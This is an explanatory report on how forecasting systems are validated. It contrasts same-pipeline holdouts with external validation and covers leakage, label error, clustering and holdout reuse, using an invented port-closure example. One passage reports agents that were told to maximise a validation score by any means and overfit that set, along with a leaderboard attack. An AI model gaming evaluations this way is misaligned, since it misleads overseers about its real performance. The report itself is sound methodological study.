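# Same-Pipeline Holdouts and External Validation in Forecasting Systems: What Each Can Support

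## The pipeline behind a forecasting system and the kinds of test data

A forecasting system takes the information available on one date and gives a probability for something that may happen later, such as a storm, a death in hospital or a change of government. Its builders judge it by comparing its forecasts with what then happened. For test cases, they can either hold back part of the data they built the system with or use data that somebody else collected, labelled or recorded independently. Both kinds of test produce scores with the same names and scales, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which kind produced it.

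In an invented example, a shipping insurer wants the probability that a given port will close within the next two weeks. Its data team gathers articles from the maritime trade press and uses a language model to turn them into 12,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the port of Santos suspend container handling for at least 24 hours before 14 March?" The same model extracts the answers from the articles. The team sets aside 2,000 randomly chosen questions and trains its forecaster on the other 10,000.

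None of the 2,000 held-out questions were used to train the forecaster, but the same outlets, prompts and question-writing model produced both them and the training questions. The *pipeline* is the whole process that turns events in the world into scored cases. It covers sources, selection, features, labels, cleaning and scoring. A *same-pipeline holdout*, or internal holdout, is a set of cases that a team produces with the same pipeline as the training data but keeps out of training. *External validation* means testing a fixed system on data whose sources, selection and labels came about independently of its pipeline.

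Real teams build forecasters much like this one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started from 248,321 news articles. One language model wrote three questions from each article, and a second discarded the bad questions and rewrote those that gave away their answers. This left 52,183 of the 744,963 candidate questions.

### What the held-back questions share with the rest

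Training and held-back questions share a pipeline, starting with the sources. The trade press covers big container terminals closely and small harbours hardly at all. A closure that no outlet reported cannot become a question in either set. Some gaps have nothing to do with the subject. Chandak and colleagues took their training articles from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times because Reuters and the Associated Press, among others, had barred web crawlers.

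Selection determines which events become cases. Newspapers write about things that happen, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that yes-or-no questions generated from news also lean toward events that happened. Many are so specific that a reasonable forecaster would start from a high probability of "no", yet the answer is "yes". Someone who knows where the questions came from is therefore much more likely to answer them correctly. In the port data, a question that mentions a crane collapse, a particular berth and a 36-hour suspension probably got those details from an article about that suspension. A forecaster can learn from the 10,000 that detailed questions tend to resolve "yes", and this will also help it on the 2,000. This is a *shortcut*, a pattern that the pipeline creates and that predicts the recorded label without predicting the event.

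The features are what the forecaster gets to read about each case, here a background paragraph and some earlier articles. The model that wrote the background had already read the outcome. In Chandak and colleagues' work, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word, although the prompts forbade it. Rewriting or rejecting questions eliminated about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest. A text search would do little for the port questions, because their answers are only "yes" or "no" and any giveaway would be a hint in the wording. Publication dates can also be unreliable. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects language-model forecasts, instead relies on the time at which a crawler fetched each article, because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029. *Leakage* is information that a real forecaster would not have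 had at the time. If it gets into the training questions, it normally gets into the held-back ones too.

If the language model labels the closure of one terminal as a closure of the whole port, it will do so in both the training and test data, and a forecaster that has learned to predict terminal closures will score well against the mistaken labels. Machine labelling can be fairly accurate. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that their system resolves questions (decides and records how they turned out) with about 95% accuracy, which would leave some 75 wrong answers among their 1,499 questions. If those errors are random, they mostly add noise to the score, but consistent errors are worse because a system can learn them.

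Cleaning removes duplicates, broken records and unclear cases. The first filter in the Chandak pipeline rejected 60% of candidate questions, most often because the article did not settle the answer clearly. A port team that did the same would remove unclear cases, such as a half-open harbour or a strike that ended at midnight, from both the training and test questions, though the insurer will still have to forecast them. Cleaning can also miss duplicates. If two outlets cover the same typhoon and their articles differ enough to pass as separate, one resulting question can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, makes the general point that test data split off from a larger block are independent only of the processing done after the split, not of anything before it, including how the data arose.

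Last, the team decides how to score the forecasts: which day's forecast counts, how to treat questions the forecaster doesn't answer, and which measure to report. The same choices apply to all 12,000 questions.

### Four measures, with small numbers

Five days of rain forecasts can illustrate the first two measures. Suppose a forecaster gave probabilities of rain of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two days when it rained, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three days when it stayed dry.

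*AUC*, which clinical papers often call the c statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one. In this example, two wet days and three dry days make six pairs. The wet-day forecast of 0.7 is higher than all three dry-day forecasts, and the wet-day forecast of 0.3 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving all five forecasts would not change the AUC, because it depends only on their order.

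The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. For the five days, the score is (0.09 + 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.176. Halving the forecasts did not change the AUC, but it raises the Brier score to 0.244.

*Calibration is* how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and checking it requires more than five days of forecasts. If it rained on about 20 of 100 days on which the forecaster said 20%, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rained on 35 of them, its 20% forecasts were too low.

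A *base-rate forecast* gives every case the same probability, the event's overall frequency. *The Corroboration Illusion* uses questions from ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and 15% of those it uses resolve "yes". Answering 0.15 every time gives a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275, with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.5, and requires no skill beyond knowing the frequency. A Brier score therefore means little without the base-rate forecast's score on the same cases. Bosse and colleagues report 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on their own questions. That would be a strong result if half of the questions resolved "yes", because the base-rate forecast would score 0.25, but it would be slightly worse than the base-rate forecast if only 15% did.

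AUC also varies more between test sets when events are rare. Camacho simulated one classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases each. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86 when 30% of cases were positive, and between 0.77 and 0.89 when 1% were. Port closures are rare, so a realistic test of the insurer's forecaster would need a large number of port-weeks.

### Kinds of test, from least to most independent

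The table sets out the tests the insurer's team could run.

| Test | Port-closure version | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to training data | Score the 10,000 training questions | Nothing | Everything, the cases included |
| Random holdout | Score the 2,000 held-back questions | The cases | All six stages |
| Grouped or temporal holdout | Hold back whole ports, or every question after a chosen date | The cases, and the ports or the period | All six stages |
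| Same recipe, new sources | Run the question writer on outlets absent from training | The outlets | Question writing, labelling, cleaning, scoring |
| Independently collected and labelled data | Use harbour authorities' own closure logs, covering quiet weeks too | Sources, selection, labels | Perhaps the period and the scoring rules |
| Prospective test | Record forecasts before the outcomes exist | The order of forecast and outcome | Any stage the team reuses |

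A model's fit to its training data can mislead more when the dataset is small. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of various sizes from the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built a model of death within 28 days on each sample and tested it on the same patients. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model built on all the records scored 0.815. In very large samples the overestimation almost disappeared.

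A random holdout removes that excess and changes nothing else. Collins and colleagues call "independent" a misnomer for two random halves of one dataset. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) considers the design weak because the parts differ in time and place only by chance. Tests within one dataset are still common. In the systematic review *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), 12% of studies used a random split and another 40% used resampling, which reuses one dataset many times. A further 32% tested on separate data, and only 2% split by time, by place or in an unstated way.

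A grouped holdout keeps all the records of one unit on the same side of the split between training and test data. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), the right unit is whatever will be new when the system goes into use. If a researcher cuts the brain-wave recordings of 30 people into 600 short segments, any claim about a new person still rests on only 30 independent units. For the insurer, the unit might be a port or a storm. If questions about one typhoon are on both sides of the split, the test partly measures whether the forecaster remembers that typhoon.

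Time can matter even more. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) used about 3.88 million second-by-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker to predict its fuel use. With a random split, a random forest, a standard method, reached an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When it was trained on earlier records and tested on later ones, its R² fell to −0.36. Under the random split, the training data included the records from one second before and one second after nearly every test record, so the model only had to fill in gaps. Simpler linear models did better under the time split than under the random one, so the choice of test also changed which model looked best.

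A temporal holdout can include people or other groups that also appear in the training data, whereas a grouped holdout excludes them. *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model* (2026) describes a hospital model for predicting positive blood cultures, with training data from 2022 and 2023 and test data from 2024. Because returning patients could appear in both periods, the investigators made a second test set of patients who were new in 2024. For a process that changes, Camacho recommends leaving a gap between the training and test data as long as the period for which the model will run without an update.

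Running the same pipeline on new sources is a *partly independent test*. Chandak and colleagues trained on articles up to April 2025 and drew their 302 test questions from Al Jazeera English, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, covering May to August of that year. The outlets and months were new. The question-writing procedure was broadly the same, though a stronger model wrote the questions and people checked them by hand. The team also scored its forecaster on 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark whose questions were selected by another group.

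For the port system, full external validation might use closure logs that harbour authorities keep for their own purposes. The authorities decide what counts as a closure, and the logs also cover weeks when nothing happened. The forecaster can still use trade news as input, since that is part of the system under test, but the list of cases and the record of what happened must come from a source other than trade news.

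Prospective tests come last in the table because they exclude leaked outcomes and *recall*, in which a language model repeats an outcome it saw in training instead of forecasting. No test on past events can fully exclude either problem. But a test with forecasts recorded in advance is still not external if the team's own question writer chooses the cases and its own labeller decides the answers. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) treats being prospective and being external as separate properties, and a test on independent data collected after the training data can have both.

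So the order in the table is rough, and independence is better judged stage by stage. If the team tests its port forecasts with new outlets and the old labeller, the test checks for quirks of the outlets. If it keeps the outlets and hires people to label the outcomes, the test checks for quirks of the labelling. Neither test is simply stronger. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, an eye-scan model that works with another hospital's camera. If that hospital sees similar patients in the same years, the model has passed a test of a new site, but its performance on a new population or in a later period is still unknown. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) uses the term "validation gap" for the difference between the setting of a test and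 the setting of intended use. For the insurer, the test setting is questions a model wrote about newsworthy ports, and the intended use covers every insured port in every fortnight of the year.

### The dispute over "external" and "validation"

"Validation" has two meanings. In machine learning, a validation set is usually the data that builders use for tuning, when they compare versions of the system and keep the one that performs best. In clinical research, validation means assessing performance. The reporting guideline *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) notes that some people call test data "validation data", while *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (2026), another guideline, uses the word only for tuning. A score on tuning data does not test the finished system, because the builders chose that system for doing well on the same data. Baygin and colleagues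 count tuning data as part of development.

Sources disagree about whether a later sample of patients from the same hospital counts as external. Steyerberg and colleagues count it as external, and so does *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found it commonly listed as external, sometimes with a note that it is a weak form. Yet Williamson, Tazare and colleagues (2022), a group that also included Ewout Steyerberg, called it internal in *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*. They tested their models on later weeks and on left-out regions of England, described all of this as internal validation, and wrote that they had been unable to do an external one.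 For Collins and colleagues, the answer depends on when the test takes place. They discuss a split by time during development under internal approaches, but testing an existing model on data obtained afterwards can be external.

Reviews from late 2026 still differ on whether temporal validation is internal or external. *From assistant to collaborator* (2026), on kidney disease, classifies a split by time within one institution's dataset as internal validation. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition* (2026), on knee replacement, counts temporal validation as external. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) calls a similar design "intermediate", and *COVID Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning Methods* (2021) calls it "internal prospective".

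The label "external validation" changes how much evidence a field appears to have. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* (2025), a review of models for gestational diabetes, lists 12 models with external validation. Nine were tested at the same centre in a different period, and three were tested on an independent sample. Independent researchers ran none of these tests.

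The generous usage is defensible because the patients are new and medical practice may have shifted. A hospital that means to go on using its own model also needs exactly this test, as de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*. But the record system, coding habits and outcome definition may not have changed. When a model writes questions from news, shortcuts come from the stages that stay the same, which favours the stricter usage. This report therefore calls a later sample from the same pipeline a *temporal holdout*, whatever name the original study used, and counts it as a same-pipeline holdout. "External validation" still requires independent sources, selection and labels, as defined above. "Tuning data" are data used to choose between versions of a system. Success in one external validation shows only that a system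 did well on those data, in that place and period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no number of such results would justify permanently calling a model "externally valid".

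## What a held-out score can prove, in theory

A same-pipeline holdout comes with a mathematical guarantee about further cases from the same pipeline. Suppose each case gets a loss between 0 and 1, such as a squared error, or a 1 for a wrong answer and a 0 for a right one. Suppose also that the team fixed the system before scoring it, and that the n holdout cases are independent draws from the pipeline. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, then puts the average loss on the holdout within

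√( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

of the expected loss on that pipeline, with probability at least 1 − d.

For the insurer's 2,000 questions and d = 0.05, this margin is 0.03. If the port forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 on the holdout, its expected score on an endless supply of such questions lies between 0.09 and 0.15, unless the holdout is an unlucky draw, which happens at most one time in 20. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

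The inequality assumes nothing about how the system works, so it applies to a huge neural network as well as a rule of thumb. Because it is so general, its margin is wide. For a system that is right about 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.018 instead of 0.03. AUC needs a different formula because it compares pairs of cases instead of averaging over single ones.

A comparison between two forecasters can be more precise than either score alone. If 15% of the port questions resolve "yes", the base-rate forecast scores 0.1275, which lies inside the range from 0.09 to 0.15, so the separate scores don't show which forecaster is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. In the paper's worked example, where the two systems' scores have a correlation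 of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the comparison by a third.

The guarantee applies to "the expected loss on that pipeline". If the trade press ignores small harbours and the resolver confuses terminals with ports, the expected loss includes those faults and the guarantee still holds.

### Sampling error, label error and difference of setting

The insurer wants to know how well the system forecasts real closures at every port it covers. The gap between the holdout score and that performance is the sum of three parts:

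- *Sampling error* is the holdout score minus the expected score on the pipeline.
- *Label error* is the expected score against the recorded answers minus the expected score against the correct answers, on the same kind of questions.
- *Difference of setting* is the expected score against correct answers on the pipeline's questions minus the same quantity in the place, period and population of intended use.

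Suppose the port forecaster gets 91% of its holdout questions right. It would get 90% on unlimited questions from the same pipeline, 84% if those questions were scored against the harbour authorities' records, and 75% across all insured ports and fortnights. Of the 16-point gap between 91% and 75%, 1 point comes from sampling error, 6 from label error and 9 from the difference in setting. If the team writes 200,000 test questions instead of 2,000, Hoeffding's margin falls from 0.03 to 0.003 and the score settles near 90%, but the other 15 points of the gap remain.

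Extra questions of the same kind can add little even to a score's precision. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 papers on shortening language-model benchmarks. On several widely used benchmarks, a subset with fewer than 20% of the test items gave results close to those of the full set.

Label errors and differences between the holdout setting and the later one can each raise or lower a holdout score. For example, random labelling mistakes lower a good forecaster's score, while a question set full of easy, well-reported cases raises it. These effects can cancel, so a close match between a holdout score and later performance does not show that the labels were sound.

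*The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a real case of label error from a software project on concert recordings. A ninety-second rule for marking improvised passages labelled several minutes of composed music as improvisation. The rule would have made the same error on a perfectly separated holdout, because the fault was in the definition of the event. Separation protects the test from leaked information about the cases.

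### When the forecaster learns the labeller's mistakes

Suppose the resolver records a port closure whenever one terminal closes, and this rule gets 10% of the port questions wrong. A model that has learned this rule perfectly scores 100% on the holdout and 90% against the truth, while a perfect forecaster of real closures scores 90% and 100% respectively. The two models disagree on about 200 of the 2,000 questions, and on all of these the recorded answer matches the first model's answer.

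The same reversal can happen with less extreme models. The table also includes two of these, one that predicts the recorded label correctly 80% of the time and one that predicts the real event correctly 85% of the time. Each model's accuracy is the same whether or not the resolver made a mistake on the question.

| Model | Score on the holdout | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the labelling rule perfectly | 100% | 90% |
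| Forecasts every real closure correctly | 90% | 100% |
| Predicts the recorded label 80% of the time | 80% | 74% |
| Predicts the real event 85% of the time | 78% | 85% |

A team that chose between the last two models by holdout score would pick the one that is 11 points worse. Adding more questions would only make the team more confident in that choice. If the same 10% of mistakes had been random, the better of two forecasters would still have scored better, given enough questions.

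Labeling each question several times, or with several language models, helps little when the errors are shared. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found that the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123. Different models share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. This result applies to those nine judges and that dataset.

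A forecaster may also share mistakes with a resolver from another company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong, but the study cites values of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The study measured forecasting errors, and the errors models make when reading an article for the answer may be less similar. Still, a second language model is a weak check on the first, and people working from the harbour logs would be a better one.

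### How much a pass or a failure should change a belief

Passing a test is evidence of skill to the extent that skilled systems pass more often than unskilled ones. Statisticians measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the system is skilled divided by its probability if the system is unskilled. Multiplying the prior odds of skill by this ratio gives the updated odds.

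Suppose the team thinks its forecaster is equally likely to have real skill or to rely on a shortcut, such as the link between detailed questions and "yes" answers. A skilled forecaster would pass the holdout with probability 0.95. The shortcut also works on the holdout, so a forecaster that relies on it would pass with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises the probability of real skill from 50% to about 51%.

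Now suppose the team tests the forecaster on the harbour logs. A skilled system might do poorly on unfamiliar ports, so it passes with probability 0.80. A system that depends on the shortcut passes with probability 0.10, because the shortcut does not exist in the logs. The ratio is 8, and a pass raises the probability of real skill to 89%. The external test is far more informative than the held-out test, even though a skilled system is more likely to fail it, because a system that depends on the shortcut is much less likely to pass.

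These probabilities are assumptions, and the 0.90 especially depends on how strong the pipeline's shortcuts are. Researchers have measured the strength of such shortcuts for questions generated from news. If an audit showed that the pipeline had no usable shortcut, the 0.90 would drop and the holdout would become better evidence.

Repeating the holdout hardly helps. Even if ten passes were independent, multiplying their ratios would bring the probability of skill to only 63%. The true figure is lower, because a shortcut that works on one random sample from a pipeline will almost certainly work on the next. A second external test adds more if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Two independent passes with a ratio of 8 each give odds of 64 to 1.

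Failure on a holdout is much more informative than success, which becomes clear once we include the possibility that the model has learned nothing useful. If skill, a shortcut and nothing useful are equally likely at the start, and a useless model passes 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability of skill from 33% to 50% because it nearly rules out the useless model. A failure lowers it to under 5%. There is little reason to expect a model that cannot predict fresh cases from its own pipeline to work elsewhere. However, a good forecaster can also fail if the holdout has bad labels.

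### Questions that come in groups

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent cases, and forecasting questions often are not independent. One typhoon may lead to 50 questions about different ports, and a forecaster that misjudges the storm will get many of them wrong together. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out for tests of AI safety, is the *design effect*:

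1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the average number of cases per group, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. The *effective sample size* is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

If the insurer's 2,000 questions form 40 groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 5.9, and the questions provide about as much information as 340 independent ones. Using 340 instead of 2,000 widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.03 to 0.07. This is approximate because the design effect describes variance, while Hoeffding's inequality requires independence. A stricter approach is to treat the 40 group averages as the independent cases, which gives a margin of 0.21.

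Asking more questions about the same storms adds only a limited amount of information. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), cases from one group are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are, or ten when the correlation is 0.1. By the formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), 36 questions about a single typhoon are worth eight independent ones, 81 are worth nine, and no number would be worth ten. Doubling the questions per storm from 50 to 100 would raise the insurer's effective sample only from 340 to about 370, whereas doubling the number of storms instead would raise it to about 680.

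The correction is large on some real benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors with and without it for reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. On RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to correct for clustering depends on how the cases were sampled. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows this with a collection of 946 documents. A sample of 1,000 sentences drawn one by one gives about as much information as 1,000 independent sentences. A sample of the same size drawn as whole documents gives about a third as much for setting a threshold that should cover 80% of cases. The insurer's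 question writer works from articles about storms and strikes, so the questions come in groups, and the team should count the groups rather than the individual questions.

When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also win by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical system forecasting 2025 American politics from 2023, when the presidential election looks like an even bet. Suppose every answer in the test follows from who wins. A calibrated forecaster says 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner, answers every question as if that result were certain, and gets either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the calibrated forecaster's, but half the time the gambler gets a perfect score and ranks first.

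### Using the same holdout again

The guarantee also assumes that the holdout played no part in building the system. Suppose the insurer's team builds 50 equally good versions of the forecaster, scores each on the holdout and keeps the best. If chance affects each score independently, the winner will look, on average, about 2.2 standard errors better than it is. At 80% accuracy, that is two percentage points on 2,000 independent questions, and nearly five if the questions carry only as much information as 340 independent ones. In practice, versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the overestimate is about one standard error.

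The formula extends easily to a list of k candidates that the team wrote down before looking at any result. The term ln(2/d) becomes ln(2k/d). Fifty candidates widen the margin from 0.030 to 0.044, and a million would widen it only to 0.066.

The difficulty begins when one result influences what the team tries next. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that the model then depends on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly. This happens even if nobody sees a test question. Meiklejohn lists ordinary ways it can happen: a developer adds a feature after seeing which songs the system confuses, drops very short tracks after they lower the score, or stops once the score looks acceptable.

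Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout can inflate its score. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a minimum size in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout. The holdout score was therefore too high by more than 13 percentage points, over nine times Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points for a fixed classifier and 10,000 cases.

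Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its average scores on the training data and the holdout. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets the training score and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If the difference is larger, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores. In the coin-toss experiment, this kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. When the researchers planted 20 weakly informative attributes in the data, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

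In *The Ladder*, also published in 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler scheme for competitions. The leaderboard changes only when a new submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. They used this scheme to recompute the rankings of a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle from its 1,785 valid submissions, and the results were very close to the original rankings. Ordinary reuse of the holdout had done little harm in that contest.

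### ImageNet collected a second time

A larger test of ordinary practice came from image recognition, where researchers had tuned models against the same public test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They used the same image sources and labelling instructions, and similar upload dates for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so sampling error could explain about one point of the ImageNet drop.

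Recht and colleagues split the drop into an adaptivity gap (the effect of tuning on the old test set), a distribution gap (the difference between the old and new images) and random sampling error. Later models lost less than earlier ones. They should have lost more if tuning had caused the drop, since their builders had seen more results on the old images. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed. The new images were apparently somewhat harder, and the researchers could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

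*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the new images' extra difficulty to how they were selected. Recht and colleagues had asked crowd workers whether each candidate showed the labelled object, then selected new images with the same rates of agreement as the old ones. A rate based on a few workers is noisy, and most candidates from the photo site were less clear than ImageNet's own pictures, so a candidate's high rate was often an overestimate. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

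The people who rebuilt ImageNet tried to copy the original pipeline and had good documentation, but a small statistical effect in the cleaning step still changed the difficulty. An insurer that changes the outlets it uses for forecasting questions, or even reruns its own question writer with a newer model, should expect the difficulty to shift too.

Later work mostly agrees that tuning on the test set does modest damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, choosing training settings such as the learning rate either on separate tuning data or directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and task, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Only two pairs of near-equal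 models swapped ranks when every model was tuned on the test set, but when only one model was, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 combinations. The experiment used 30 random settings per run, and a search that learns from earlier results could overfit more.

Such searches are now routine, because language-model agents can run them unattended. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents develop models on eight datasets while querying a validation set. A fresh agent, given a 32-token summary of the winning strategy and no access to that set, largely matched the result. A message that short can carry little information about the quirks of particular test cases, which may explain why reusing a validation set does so little harm. The team also gave some agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of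 102 checkpoints, these agents' validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data. For agents that rewrite their own prompts and code, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling them only whether a change was accepted and limiting the total risk of error over the run.

Leaderboards with several criteria are easier to overfit. A new entry counts as progress if it is best under any one weighting of the criteria, so each test case leaks more information. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the leaderboard released task-by-task profiles of the leading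 entries, an attacker who came first on the reused data failed to come first on held-back data in 95% of trials, compared with about 49% when the leaderboard released only new overall records. They leave open how often honest development leads to the same overfitting.

A forecasting team therefore has reason to log every use of its holdout and to keep some questions in reserve. But reuse affects only how well the holdout score represents the pipeline. Avoiding reuse does not reduce label error or the difference between the test setting and the setting of use.

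### The number of settings

Questions from one pipeline share whatever is peculiar to that pipeline, just as questions about one typhoon share whatever is peculiar to that storm. For a claim about new hospitals, ports or years, the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals, ports or years in the test.

Suppose a clinical model's true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. This figure is assumed, but researchers have measured this kind of variation in real models. The difference in AUC between two randomly chosen hospitals has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, and is smaller than about 0.14 in 95% of cases. If the model's true AUC is 0.80 at the hospital that tested it, its true AUC at the next hospital could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.94. Testing a million patients at the first hospital would estimate the 0.80 precisely but would not narrow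 that range.

Testing at more hospitals helps in two ways. The first is that it narrows the likely range for the next hospital's AUC. With k hospitals in the test, the gap between their average AUC and the next hospital's has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(1 + 1/k). For ten hospitals the 95% range is about ±0.10, and adding more would barely narrow it, because the next hospital would still differ from the average. The second and larger benefit is that a team can estimate the standard deviation between hospitals, the 0.05 in this formula, which it cannot do from a test at one hospital. Five hospitals give only a rough estimate. If that estimate were 0.05, its uncertainty would widen the 95% range for the next hospital to about ±0.15.

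The insurer's random holdout covers many ports but only one question writer, one labeller and one period of news. If the holdout has enough questions about each port, the team can use it to estimate how performance varies between well-reported ports, but not between labellers or ways of choosing questions, because it includes only one of each.

### Questions that an internal holdout can answer

An internal holdout is better than an external test for detecting overfitting to the training cases. A large gap between training and holdout scores shows that a model has memorised particulars of those cases. In the coin-toss experiment by Dwork and colleagues, a fresh sample from the same source revealed that the classifier was useless. A low score on an external test is harder to interpret because it could come from overfitting, different labels or a different population.

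A held-out score is also a reasonable way to choose between versions of a system. The ImageNet results show that rankings can hold under a shift that lowers every model's score by more than ten points. Rankings should hold when the candidates have similar strengths and weaknesses, as image classifiers with a common training set largely do. They are unreliable when only some candidates can exploit a quirk of the pipeline. A forecaster fine-tuned on the insurer's 10,000 questions had ample opportunity to learn the question writer's habits, unlike a general-purpose model, so the holdout favours the fine-tuned one for reasons that may have nothing to do with ports.

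Finally, the holdout estimates real performance when the system will work on cases from the same pipeline. In *train test split*, a blog post on benchmark reuse, levon003 (2025) reports from experience that a test set that closely mirrors the deployed environment predicts true performance very well, as long as the team keeps refreshing it and conditions change only modestly. A spam filter that sorts next week's mail on the same server comes close to this case.

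The port insurer could write policies that pay out whenever the news-based resolver records a closure, so that the recorded answer is the event the company needs to forecast. Mistaking terminal closures for port closures would then cost the insurer money, but it would not make the test wrong. The team would still have to draw its test questions from the ports and periods that the policies cover, including quiet weeks that no newspaper reports on.

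## Experiments with forecasting questions generated from news

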